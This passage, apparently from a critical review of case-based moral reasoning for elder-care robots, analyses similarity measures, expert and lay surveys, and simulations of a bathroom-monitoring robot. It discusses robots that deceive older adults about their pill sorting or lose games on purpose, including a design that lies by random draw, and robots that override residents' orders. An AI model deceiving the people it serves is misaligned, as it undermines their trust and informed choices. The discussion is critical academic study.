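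A rated distance at least comes from somebody's moral judgement, but a person must compare each new case with some of the stored ones before the model can place it. Fifty stored cases make 1,225 pairs, and the robot must then wait for more comparisons with each query. If a carer is available to make them, it would be quicker to ask her whether the robot should go in.

Using similarity to choose a moral principle may also be circular. Verheyen and Peterson concede that their method doesn't capture how people balance conflicting principles, because people rate similarity after doing the balancing. Their results fit this. They made another map from the students' choices of principle alone, counting two cases as similar if a student had chosen the same principle for both, and it closely resembled the map from the similarity ratings. So people may find two cases morally similar partly because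 they have already decided that the same principle applies, in which case they can't be using similarity to decide which principle to apply.

If the aim is prediction, it is harmless for a similarity rating to contain the carer's moral view already, since that makes it a good predictor of her verdict. Verheyen and Peterson also suggest using ratings to check consistency, by looking for people who rate two cases as similar but apply different principles to them. They say that using ratings to work out what one ought to do requires assuming that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate.

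Computed distances don't have the circularity problem, because the designer fixes the formula before anyone knows the verdict. The program can also compute a distance for any new situation instantly. But nothing guarantees that this distance reflects moral similarity. The wellbeing score for the medicines, for example, put two missed painkillers next to a missed blood-pressure tablet, although the expert treated these cases differently.

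A designer can check the computed distances against a few ratings. The carer could rate 30 pairs of stored cases for moral similarity, and the designer could look for pairs that she rates as much more or less alike than their computed distance implies. A large mismatch suggests a missing feature or a bad weight. This takes far less of her time than rating every pair, and the robot can still work alone afterwards.

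### When similarity doesn't behave like distance

Any distance has to satisfy three conditions. The distance from a thing to itself is zero and no other distance is smaller, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

This last condition is called the triangle inequality. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argues that people's similarity judgements can break all of these conditions, and his evidence is strongest against the second.

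Tversky asked two groups of 77 Israeli students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. One group rated how similar the first country was to the second, and the other group rated how similar the second was to the first. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse. In a separate group, 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea".

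Tversky explains this with a model that compares features instead of measuring distance. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A and B) − αf(A only) − βf(B only)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People who ask how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so the features that only a has count for more, and α is larger than β. Suppose a quiet bathroom stay has three noteworthy features and a famous emergency has five, and they share two. If all features are equally prominent, θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the quiet stay to the emergency is 2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6. The similarity of the emergency to the quiet stay is 2 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.6.

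Carers probably compare new cases with memorable ones. If a resident died behind a locked door last winter, staff will often be reminded of that death when another resident doesn't answer. A model that predicts their verdicts might therefore need to give the memorable case more influence than its distance from the new one warrants. The case may not deserve that influence, because a memorable event isn't necessarily a good guide to ordinary evenings.

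Verheyen and Peterson asked respondents how similar two cases were without making either one the starting point, so their survey couldn't have detected this effect. Tversky's model predicts symmetry for questions of that kind, and he accepts that symmetry is often a useful approximation.

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. A care robot's cases could follow the same pattern. In the first, the robot follows a healthy resident into the bathroom against her orders. In the second, it enters the bathroom against a resident's orders after 40 minutes of silence. In the third, it wakes a resident who hasn't stirred in her armchair for 40 minutes. The second case resembles the first because both override an order, and it resembles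 the third because both respond to a long silence. The first and third have little in common, but if a designer puts the second case 0.3 from each of them, the triangle inequality means they can't be more than 0.6 apart.

Tversky presented the countries as a reason for doubt, without claiming a refutation. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested the idea with ratings. They assumed a common rule in psychology, that similarity equals e^(−distance), which turns the triangle inequality into a rule about products:

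S(a, c) ≥ S(a, b) × S(b, c)

If the two closer pairs each have a similarity of 0.8, for example, the remaining pair must have a similarity of at least 0.64. Yearsley and colleagues analysed ratings from 388 people and estimated that careless answers would break the rule up to 25% of the time. The actual rate was significantly higher than that for 4 of 19 sets of three countries and 10 of 21 other sets of three. It was 41% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59% for a razor, a knife and a fork. They had picked sets that seemed likely to break the rule, and none were moral cases, so the experiment shows that violations happen but not how often they would occur among a carer's judgements.

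These findings weaken the claim that distance can represent similarity in general, but they matter less for the nearest-neighbour method, which needs only a measure of how close each stored case is to the query. The vote never uses the distance between two stored cases or compares the same pair in both directions. A designer could therefore replace the distance formula with a similarity score like Tversky's, convert the scores to positive voting weights and leave the rest of the program alone. Euclidean distance with fixed weights, one of the usual formulas, always satisfies all three conditions, so it cannot exactly match a carer's sense of likeness that breaks them, whatever the weights.

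### Features that count for an act and against it

Another objection is that a feature's contribution to a verdict may depend on context. According to the *holism of reasons*, which the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one context can count against it, or not count at all, in another. Dancy uses this view to support moral particularism. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, describes particularism as rejecting both strict moral principles and the idea that moral ability consists in applying them to particular cases.

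Pleasure is a simple example. If an act is harmless, the fact that somebody enjoys it is a reason in its favour. If the act is cruel, the torturer's enjoyment makes it worse. Suppose an expert scores the four combinations 0, 1, −1 and −2, as in the table. An additive model gives each feature one fixed contribution and adds them up:

score = a + b × cruelty + c × pleasure

Here cruelty and pleasure are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Pleasure raises the score by 1 in the harmless cases and lowers it by 1 in the cruel ones, so its average effect is zero. The least-squares fit is a = 0.5, b = −2 and c = 0.

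| Act | Expert's score | Additive model | Nearest stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no pleasure | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless, with pleasure | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cruel, no pleasure | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Cruel, with pleasure | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

The additive model gives pleasure no weight, although pleasure matters in every case. A model that stores the four cases reproduces all the scores with K = 1. With K = 3 and the bathroom robot's vote weights, the averages are 0, 0.43, −1 and −1.43. These averages are less extreme, but pleasure still improves a harmless act and worsens a cruel one.

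Reproducing stored answers is not much of an achievement, however. Suppose the expert hasn't yet judged the cruel act with pleasure. That case's two nearest neighbours are the cruel act without pleasure, at −1, and the harmless act with pleasure, at 1. Their average is 0, so the model would rate enjoying cruelty as morally neutral. An additive model fitted to the same three cases also gives 0. Once the expert has judged the fourth case, the case-based model can reproduce a reversal that the additive model can't represent, in which pleasure improves a harmless act but worsens a cruel one, but it can't predict that reversal from the first three cases.

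If any feature might reverse its effect in any combination, the expert would have to judge all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features, and 50 judged cases cover fewer than 5% of them. In practice, many features probably work the same way almost everywhere. It is hard to think of a situation, for example, in which a resident's past falls are a reason to worry less about a long silence. The number of judgements needed under holism therefore depends on how common reversals are. Researchers could estimate this by asking carers to judge pairs of cases that differ in a single feature, and repeating the comparison with the other features set in several different ways.

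A defender of additive models can reply that the example describes pleasure too crudely. If one feature records innocent pleasure and another records pleasure in cruelty, with contributions of 1 and −1, and cruelty itself contributes −1, the sums match all four scores. Adding a term for the combination of cruelty and pleasure gives the same result. But someone must first notice that pleasure, which otherwise raises the score, lowers it when the act is cruel. Ten features form 45 pairs, any of which might need its own term.

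### Whether one set of weights can suit every context

A distance formula doesn't encode whether a feature counts for or against an act, so that information has to come from the stored verdicts. Silence, for example, is a reason to check on someone in the bathroom in the afternoon and a reason to leave them alone in bed at 3 a.m. The program can give the right verdict in both situations if it has cases of each and gives enough weight to the room and the hour.

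It works less well when a feature's importance depends on the context, as it did with the battery level. Suppose the resident has been out of sight for 40 minutes with her daughter, and the query is whether the robot should look for her. The carer has already judged that the robot should not interrupt when the resident has been with a visitor for 5 minutes, and that it should check when she has been alone for 40 minutes. If the program divides minutes by 30 and codes a visitor as 1 and no visitor as 0, the first case is 35/30 = 1.17 away from the query and the second is 1 away, so the robot follows the second and interrupts the visit.

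Reducing the weight on minutes everywhere would fix this verdict but make the robot worse at telling a short solitary stay from a long one. Skillicorn and colleagues conclude from examples like this that similarity between a social robot's cases can't be just a single metric on a vector space.

The natural reply is to let the weights in the distance formula vary with the query. If the weight on minutes falls to 0.1 when a visitor is present, the visitor case is 0.37 from the query and the solitary case is 1 away, so the robot follows the visitor case and leaves them alone. Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces inspired Peterson's method, also lets context determine how much attention each property gets.

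Varying weights also remove the conflict with Tversky's findings. If minutes have a weight of 1 in one case and 0.25 in another, and the cases differ by 0.4 on that feature alone, the distance is 0.4 measured from the first and 0.2 measured from the second. The triangle inequality can also fail. The result is not strictly a distance, but the vote doesn't require a strict distance.

Yearsley and colleagues point out that a model with adjustable attention weights can accommodate violations of the triangle inequality, but explains them only after the fact unless something independent determines the weights. The same problem applies to moral verdicts, because a designer who is free to choose new weights for every query can make almost any stored case the nearest. Skillicorn and colleagues add that when different comparisons use different features, it's unclear how to put the resulting scores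 on one scale.

Learning separate weights for each context from the verdicts would need far more cases than an expert is likely to provide. If 50 cases are spread evenly over five contexts, each context has ten cases for estimating perhaps ten weights. It would be better to start with one set of weights and ask the carer for exceptions, such as "time matters much less when she has company", before looking at the verdicts those exceptions would produce.

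A strict particularist would expect such an exception to have exceptions of its own. If the visitor is a relative the resident fears, for example, 40 minutes out of sight is more worrying than if the resident were alone. But a designer can use a rule that has exceptions. Misselhorn cites Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who argue that principles can capture part of morality even if no set of exceptionless principles captures all of it. The carer can judge the case of the frightening relative and add it to the case base, but her verdict will help only if the vector records who the visitor is.

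## Whose judgement the cases record

The carer in the examples so far is a practitioner, someone who does the work the robot is supposed to help with. A designer could instead ask an ethicist for her own view of each case, or ask her what a particular theory, such as utilitarianism, implies about it. All three case bases would have the same format, but their verdicts would mean different things.

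A practitioner's verdict records what an experienced carer would accept. An ethicist's own verdict comes from someone trained to give and criticise moral reasons, who may never have worked in a care home. A verdict that applies a named theory needn't be anyone's opinion about what to do, since a scholar can report that Kant's ethics forbids a comforting lie and still think the lie is acceptable.

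### One carer's opinions

For the medication robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024), an elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience in care facilities gave an opinion on every case. The two ethicists in that study rated the finished robot but supplied no cases. For the bathroom robot, an experienced practitioner validated the case base. Validating answers is easier than supplying them but probably less informative, because people tend to accept a plausible answer even if they would have written a different one. A designer can check for this by removing some of the answers and asking the practitioner to fill them in.

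Ramanayake and Nallur connect the case base to virtue ethics, which judges character before acts and holds that people learn to act well by observing virtuous people. The practitioner serves as the robot's example. Ten years of work in care homes is good evidence that she knows the job, but weaker evidence that she is a moral example.

One carer's verdicts are likely to be more consistent with each other than verdicts collected from several people, and the designer can ask her about any that look odd. They are also the right data if the aim is to predict her judgements. But they can't show whether another carer would agree. If she says the robot may merely record two missed painkillers, this could be standard professional judgement, personal leniency or a slip, and the designer can't tell which from the case base.

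Ramanayake and Nallur's frequent use of the plural "experts" is therefore a problem. They say the robot keeps to a rule if "most of the experts" disagree with breaking it, and the robot's explanation for bending a rule describes the action as "considered desirable by experts". A resident's family would reasonably take this to mean that several professionals had agreed. "An experienced carer considered this acceptable in similar cases" would be more accurate. Having a few other carers judge a sample of the cases would give at least a rough idea of how often carers disagree.

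### A robot with six sets of cases

Chen and colleagues asked many more people. Their pill-sorting robot has to choose between an honest assessment and false encouragement. They collected 100 responses in January 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and call the result "folk morality". They also invited 30 ethics experts to take a survey and received 22 valid responses in February.

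The experts' answers fill five further sets of cases:

- **Utilitarianism**, which aims at the best overall consequences
- **Kantian ethics**, which is based on duties that don't depend on consequences
- **Social justice theory**, following John Rawls
- **The ethics of care**, which emphasises relationships and dependence
- **Virtue ethics**

As *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* explains, the experts judged what a person using each framework would decide. The laypeople gave their own opinions.

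The robot then makes its decision in five steps:

1. Someone chooses one of the six sets in advance.
2. The robot describes the situation with two yes-or-no features, whether the learner's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the learner is calm or frustrated.
3. It finds the most similar case in the chosen set, for example by Euclidean distance.
4. It draws an action at random, using the proportions in the survey. If 30% of the responses for that case favoured deception, the robot deceives with a probability of 30%.
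5. It draws a gesture to go with the action, such as a happy movement, using probabilities set by the researchers.

Two yes-or-no features allow only four situations. If each set covers all four, the robot needs 24 cases, and every query matches one of them exactly, at distance zero. The system then works as a lookup table and avoids the problems of measuring moral similarity. Those problems would arise as soon as someone added more features, which Chen and colleagues say is easy to do.

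The choice of set may matter more than anything the robot calculates afterwards. In an earlier plan for the project, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed using simulated moral emotions such as guilt and empathy to select the framework. The 2022 version leaves the choice to a person, which seems better for now because a resident's family can ask that person why the robot follows Kant with their mother and utilitarianism with another resident.

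### What people thought about the lie

A companion paper, *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), compares the pill-sorting task with a board game against a child. When both learners were doing badly, laypeople and four of the five theories were conservative about deceiving the older adult. The paper does not list social justice theory among the four. In this riskiest situation, a robot based on folk morality or any of those four theories would have leaned towards honesty.

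*A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, another paper based on the two surveys, argues that such overlap makes it more likely that an act is appropriate. The argument is sensible if laypeople and ethicists tend to make different mistakes, but weaker if both groups have absorbed the same customs.

The original surveys asked about people deceiving other people. Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, call it largely an open question whether such answers apply to robots. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, tested this with three new online surveys in early 2023. One described a human deceiver in writing (86 respondents after exclusions), one described a robot in writing (82), and one added videos of the robot (78). The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception, combined across questions about different moods and levels of performance.

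| Task | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills with an older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Board game with a child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

A case base built from the answers about humans would make a robot more likely to lose a game on purpose than people want a robot to be. The pill-sorting result is less clear, because acceptance rose back to 23% when respondents saw a video. Different people took each survey, so some of these differences may come from who answered.

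The surveys also suggest that people's stated reasons can leave out facts that affect their verdicts. Among those who opposed all deception in pill sorting, the most common reason was that mistakes with medicines can be fatal. In the two robot surveys, nobody's explanation for the pill-sorting task mentioned whether the learner was calm or frustrated, but the verdicts suggest that it mattered. When the learner was doing well, 32 of the 78 people in the video survey accepted deceiving a frustrated older adult, and only 19 accepted deceiving a calm one. In the robot survey without videos, 19 of 81 accepted deceiving a frustrated older adult, and 13 of 82 accepted deceiving a calm one. A designer who asks a carer which facts her verdict depended on should therefore also vary the facts and see whether the verdict changes.

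### When experts disagree about the same case

If several experts judge each case, the designer has to decide what to store. The main options are the majority's verdict, the average score, the full distribution of scores, or a separate case base for each expert.

Suppose ten carers score two behaviours for a case in which someone has been silent in the bathroom for 17 minutes. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as acceptable. Six carers give going in 0.9 and four give it 0.1. Calling through the door every minute is irritating but harmless, and six carers give it 0.6 and four give it 0.55.

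| What the designer stores | Going in | Calling through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distribution | Six at 0.9, four at 0.1 | Six at 0.6, four at 0.55 |
| Separate case bases | Six accept, four refuse | All ten accept |

The two behaviours have the same average rating. The average for going in is mild approval, although six of the carers strongly approve and the other four strongly object. The majority verdict doesn't show this split either.

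*What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of six language models with those of 82 people, scoring each model by how often it matched the human majority. GPT-4 differed from the majority on only two questions, both about whether a robot should play badly on purpose after a child makes a poor move. The majorities against this were 54% and 52%. On the closer question, the vote would have been tied if two people in the majority had changed their answers.

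It is usually best to store each expert's verdict under her name. The designer can calculate a majority, an average or a distribution from the individual verdicts later, but can't recover the verdicts from any of these summaries. The robot can also run a query separately on each expert's cases, act if the answers agree, and ask a person if they don't. This requires every expert to judge enough cases for her own case base to be useful. If ten carers each judged 50 cases, at a minute per case, they would need more than eight hours in total.

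Dividing the cases among the carers would save time but could be misleading. If a strict carer judges all the morning cases and a lenient one judges all the evening cases, the model will treat the time of day as morally important. Every carer therefore needs to judge some of the same cases.

The designer should also find out why the carers disagree. The four who refuse entry may be imagining a healthy resident and the six a frail one. In that case the description needs another feature, and adding it may resolve the disagreement. Or the carers may agree on the facts but value privacy differently. Neither more detail nor more cases will settle that. Somebody has to decide the care home's policy, preferably after asking the residents, because their privacy and safety are at stake.

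### Acting on a surveyed proportion

Chen and colleagues preserve disagreement by storing proportions, but then their robot acts on them by chance. This is hard to defend for a task like pill sorting. Suppose 14% of answers accept a robot's deception, as in the written robot survey, and the robot makes a fresh draw each time it gives feedback. Over ten rounds, the probability that it lies at least once is

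1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78

A robot that follows a survey in which 86% of the answers opposed deception would probably deceive the learner at least once in a single session. The people who objected presumably didn't mean that an occasional lie was all right.

Drawing at random is also a poor way to predict what people think. If a share q of them hold the majority view, a robot that always follows the majority agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability q. A robot that draws its action from the same proportions agrees with probability q² + (1 − q)². The difference is

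q − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

which is never negative when q is at least one half. With q = 0.86, the agreement is 86% for the majority rule and 76% for the random draw. The two are equal only if people are evenly split or unanimous.

A lottery has some merit when opinion is evenly divided, because it gives neither side permanent control over the robot. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* makes the related suggestion that, when no consensus exists, a robot could arguably do something that at least some people would find reasonable, but adds that this is easier to defend when the stakes and risks are low. Letting a child win a board game might be low-stakes enough, but misleading someone about whether she can sort her medicines safely isn't. Even in the board game, one could choose a reasonable action and stick to it, whereas a lottery could have the robot lie one day and tell the truth the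 next in the same situation, for no reason that anyone could give the learner.

The proportions in the theory-based sets reflect disagreement about what a theory implies, whereas those for laypeople reflect disagreement about what to do. If 30% of ethicists say that utilitarianism permits a lie, some of their disagreement with the others may be about the facts, or about how to apply the theory. Arkin and colleagues point out that utilitarians can differ on whether the number of people affected matters more than how long the effect lasts, and on how widely to draw the boundaries of the problem. But if the ethicists still disagree once those points are fixed, some of them have probably made a mistake, and a robot shouldn't reproduce a mistake 30% of the time.

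The proportions are also imprecise. With 22 replies, one expert who changes her mind moves the result by 4.5 percentage points. If the true split is even, random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 21 points, compared with about 10 points for 100 laypeople. Neither group was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Whether ethicists judge more consistently

It is difficult to say who qualifies as an ethicist, which complicates any attempt to avoid some of these problems by asking only ethicists for their own views. The survey team counted philosophy professors who taught ethics as ethics experts, a test that *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* describes as imperfect. Such professors may know little about robots or care.

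There is also evidence on whether training in philosophy makes moral judgement more stable. Experiments have shown that laypeople's verdicts shift with irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, describes the "expertise defence", which holds that one can't assume the same of trained philosophers. According to Tobia et al., this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences.

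Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of scenarios affects the moral judgements of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned the distinctions between intended and merely foreseen harm and between acting and failing to act, as well as moral luck, which is the influence of chance outcomes on how much blame someone deserves. The order effects were of similar size in all groups. Order also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which gives reason to doubt that ethicists' principles will keep their verdicts steady.

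A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), used the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death, and a choice between public health programmes whose results were described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Order and wording affected philosophers no less than academics from other fields. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who reported a stable opinion beforehand or claimed expertise on the issue.

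These results remove one reason for preferring ethicists, but they don't show that carers do any better. The scenarios were short and artificial, and none was about elder care, where a philosopher who changes her mind about trolley problems might have steady views. The experiments do justify treating any expert's verdicts as sensitive to order until someone has checked. If a carer judges 50 cases in one sitting, a run of emergencies at the start could affect how she judges the ordinary evenings that follow. If the designer repeats some cases a few weeks later to check for slips, reversing their order will also test for order effects.

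### The case for asking practitioners anyway

The best argument for using practitioners' judgement is that many of the questions are partly factual. A carer knows how often 17 minutes of silence means a resident has fallen, how residents react when staff walk in on them, and whether a report about skipped tablets leads to a kind conversation or a scolding, while an ethicist would have to ask. Carers also find out what happened after many of their decisions, which should improve their sense of the risks, though it can't tell them how much privacy is worth.

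Practitioners also make these decisions already and answer for them. A resident who objects to a carer's judgement can usually complain to the carer or her manager. It would be strange if a professor who had never met the resident could permit the robot to do things that the people responsible for the resident would refuse to do.

A practitioner may approve of something only because everyone in her workplace does it. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* calls this the fallacy of common practice, and gives the example of drivers who speed because most others do. The paper raises it as a problem for folk morality, but it applies to professions too. Ethicists can help even if their own verdicts are no more consistent than practitioners'. They can ask a carer why two similar cases got opposite verdicts, or whether a habit such as entering without knocking has any justification beyond saving time.

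For an elder-care robot, then, practitioners should probably supply most of the verdicts, and ethicists should concentrate on cases that carers disagree about or that involve overriding a resident. Residents should also have a say, because *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* notes that some people may prefer comfort to honesty. A resident about to practise sorting pills can say whether she wants encouragement or the plain truth, and her answer is a better guide to how the robot should treat her than the opinions of many strangers.

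### Which situations get judged

The cases record an expert's judgement only of the situations she was shown. In all six medication cases, the simulated resident keeps snoozing or acknowledging the reminder without taking the medicine. He never explains himself, asks for a nurse or says that the tablets make him ill. Even if a carer judges these cases very well, her answers may be a poor guide to a resident who does any of those things.

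A designer who invents cases will tend to choose ones that make the dilemma clear. Carers who suggest cases from memory will probably choose dramatic ones. Both kinds are useful, but a robot trained only on them would have few examples of the dull situations in which it should do nothing.

Records of real interactions would help to correct this. In Ramanayake and Nallur's scenario, an offsite care worker reviews records of the interactions between robot and resident several times a week. A random sample of these would show how often each kind of situation occurs, and the care worker could judge some of them to provide new cases. She should record her verdict before seeing what the robot did, since otherwise she may just approve its choice. The designer would still have to add rare emergencies by hand, because a random sample might contain none.

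### Judgements that go out of date

A verdict can become outdated when new facts emerge, for example when a pharmacist learns that missing a certain medicine is more dangerous than people thought. The same can happen when a care home changes its policy or carers change their minds about what residents are owed. Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating the case base regularly because ethics evolves.

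Adding or correcting one case may not change the model's verdict. Suppose a care home decides that staff must hear about every missed dose of a certain sleeping tablet. In one stored case, the carer changes the verdict on merely recording a missed dose from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Even when a query matches this case exactly, the other two neighbours can outvote it. If both are older cases 0.15 away that are still labelled "acceptable", they win by 13.33 to 10 under the medication robot's voting rule. The designer therefore has to find the nearby cases that depended on the old policy and ask the carer about those as well.

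Reducing every case's weight as it gets older would be easier, but it would weaken good verdicts along with bad ones. A carer's verdict that the robot shouldn't follow a healthy resident into the bathroom after two minutes is no less correct five years later. It makes more sense to store the date and reason for each verdict, and to review the relevant cases when a medicine, a policy or a resident's condition changes.

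Ramanayake and Nallur suggest adjusting the case base when changes to the robot's character settings don't produce the desired behaviour. But if a manager who wants fewer night-time alerts changes the carer's verdicts from "report" to "record", the robot will still tell families that experts considered its behaviour desirable. The case base should therefore keep the carer's original verdicts and show the name of whoever changed them beside the new ones.

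## How the model performed in simulated elder care

The governor compares the verdict from the nearest cases with fixed rules. If the verdict conflicts with a rule, the robot's character settings determine whether it may break that rule. A simulated robot's good or bad behaviour may therefore be only partly due to the case base.

### From a stored opinion to a recommendation

At every step of the simulation, the robot lists the behaviours it could carry out next. The governor assesses each of them as follows:

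1. It checks the behaviour against the rules and records which ones it would break.
2. It calculates the behaviour's utilities.
3. It retrieves the expert's opinion, with the intention behind it.
4. If the opinion and the rules agree, it follows them.
5. If they conflict, it checks whether the utilities meet thresholds set by the robot's character. In the medication robot, the expected risk also has to be low enough.
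6. If the behaviour passes these checks, the governor allows it to break the rule. Otherwise the rule stands.

The bathroom robot has three rules. It may not enter a forbidden room until the resident lifts the ban, it must move away when told to, and it may not go to charge while its battery is above 25%. The medication robot must obey the resident's instructions and must alert a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine.

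Whoever sets up the robot gives each value a number from 1 to 10. In the bathroom simulation, Ramanayake and Nallur set wellbeing to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3. The medication robot has settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk propensity, which is its willingness to take risks. Ramanayake and Nallur explain in the slides for *A Virtuous Care-Robot?* that a higher setting for a value lowers the utility a behaviour needs before it may break a rule, and that a higher risk propensity raises the risk the governor accepts.

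As an invented example of how this could work, suppose a behaviour has to score at least 1 − C/10 on the value it serves and at least C/10 − 1 on the value it harms, where C is the setting for that value. With wellbeing set to 9 and autonomy to 3, going into the bathroom needs to score at least 0.1 on wellbeing and −0.7 on autonomy. It scores 0.7 and −0.7, so it just passes. If the autonomy setting were raised to 4, the autonomy threshold would rise to −0.6 and the robot would never go in.

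It would never go in because the scores for going in are fixed at the same values after 2 minutes as after 40. Thresholds on those scores can allow or forbid entry in general, but they can't determine when it happens. The timing has to depend on the stored opinions or, if the governor also takes it into account, on the falling wellbeing score for staying outside.

Ramanayake and Nallur let the robot break a rule only when the expert opinion and the robot's character both oppose the rule. The character settings can therefore block a mistaken "acceptable" from the case base, but they can't correct a mistaken "unacceptable". In that case the robot obeys the rule, as it would without a case base. A robot whose case base rarely finds the exceptions would look like a plain rule-follower in most runs, and an observer might not notice the problem.

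### Five runs outside the bathroom

Ramanayake and Nallur tested three robots in the same five situations. One only obeys the rules, another is utilitarian and chooses the behaviour with the best combined utility, and the third has the case base and character settings described above. In every run, the resident orders the robot not to follow them.

| Situation | Rule-follower | Utilitarian | Case-based |
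|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal 10-minute stay | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. Slow 20-minute stay | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 4. 10-minute stay, battery at 8% | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, looks for resident at 9, charges at 36, looks again at 44 | Charges at step 26, looks for resident at 47 |
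| 5. 10-minute stay, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

In situation 3, the resident stays in the bathroom for 40 steps of half a minute each, and the case-based robot goes in at step 43. She is still inside then, so the count must start before she reaches the bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur say the robot enters at around the average stay plus one standard deviation, which is 30 steps. The door therefore closes at about step 13, and the robot goes in about 15 minutes later. The utilitarian robot takes more than two hours to go in.

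Situation 2 is the best evidence for the design. The case-based robot enters the room when a resident is unconscious on the floor, while the rule-following robot would leave the resident there indefinitely. In situation 3 the case-based robot enters unnecessarily, which Ramanayake and Nallur attribute to its limited view of its surroundings.

At step 43, however, the robot has the same information in situations 2 and 3. Any robot that relies on this information and goes in during one will also go in during the other. Whether 15 minutes is a good time to go in therefore depends on how often a long silence turns out to be an emergency.

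If ordinary stays follow a bell curve with an average of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, a robot that always went in after 15 minutes would interrupt about 16% of them. If one visit in a thousand involves a fall that leaves the resident unable to get out, the robot would make about 160 needless entries for every useful one. Some residents might accept that, but many would switch the robot off.

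The simulated robot can only stay outside, go in or recharge. A carer would usually knock or call out first, and a real robot could do the same or send for help, so the simulation makes the choice between privacy and safety harsher than it needs to be.

In situation 5, when the person has had three past emergencies, the robot goes in at step 23, about 5 minutes after the door closes. At that point the wellbeing formula gives staying outside a score of 0.999, almost the maximum, because a flaw in the formula makes the early part of a stay look safer for someone with past emergencies. The formula can't have prompted the robot to go in, so the stored opinions presumably did. This is the clearest sign in the simulation that the case base can correct a badly designed utility.

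The correction may go too far, although Ramanayake and Nallur praise the robot for recognising the change in context. Five minutes is half the average stay, and on the same bell curve, about 84% of ordinary visits last longer than that. If a resident had fallen three times, the robot would walk in on all of those visits, against her orders. An experienced carer might want the robot to be quicker with her than with other residents, but it's hard to believe the carer would want it to interrupt most of her visits.

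The published description of situation 5 also seems to contain a mistake. A 10-minute stay would end at about step 33, but the utilitarian robot goes in at step 82. Either the resident stayed much longer than the description says, or the robot lost track of her after she came out.

In situation 4, the case base recommends charging from step 13, but the governor doesn't allow it until step 26. Ramanayake and Nallur take this as a sign that the robot doesn't bend rules too much. But going to charge at 8% breaks none of the three rules, so it's unclear what rule bending the delay prevented. The case-based robot differs from the rule-follower only in looking for the resident at step 47, when she should already have left the bathroom.

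These five runs don't show that the robot needs a case base. A rule-following robot would match the case-based robot in the first three situations if it had one extra rule, to go in once a stay exceeds the resident's average by one standard deviation. Another rule for residents with past emergencies would cover the fifth. The argument for a case base was that nobody can foresee every exception, and testing it requires situations the designers didn't have in mind when they built the robot.

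### Why the utilitarian robot waits two hours

The utilitarian robot makes the case-based one look quick, but its long wait comes from the way the designers set it up. It scores each behaviour with the formula

U = (Au + W + Av × e^(−Av)) / 3

where Au, W and Av are the scores for autonomy, wellbeing and availability. Scores above 0.5 count as 1 and negative scores as 0. Availability is the same whether the robot stays outside or goes in, so only autonomy and wellbeing can separate the two. Going in gets −0.7 + 0.7 = 0, and staying outside gets 1 + W. Since W never quite falls to −1, staying outside always has the higher score.

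By this formula the robot should never go in. It probably goes in because the difference between the two scores eventually becomes too small for the program to register, and the robot's preference for following the resident then breaks the tie. The published entry times fit this explanation. If the door closes at about step 13, then in both situations 2 and 5 the difference has shrunk to less than a millionth when the robot goes in.

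The case-based robot's settings strongly favour wellbeing, at 9 against 3 for autonomy, whereas the utilitarian robot gives the two equal weight. For a resident with no past emergencies, the utilitarian robot would have gone in after 18 minutes if the designers had counted wellbeing twice, and after 13 minutes if they had counted it three times, to match the other robot's ratio. Both figures come from dividing the weighted sum by the total weight. Because a small change to one weight removes nearly the whole two-hour gap, the comparison provides almost no evidence about utilitarian reasoning.

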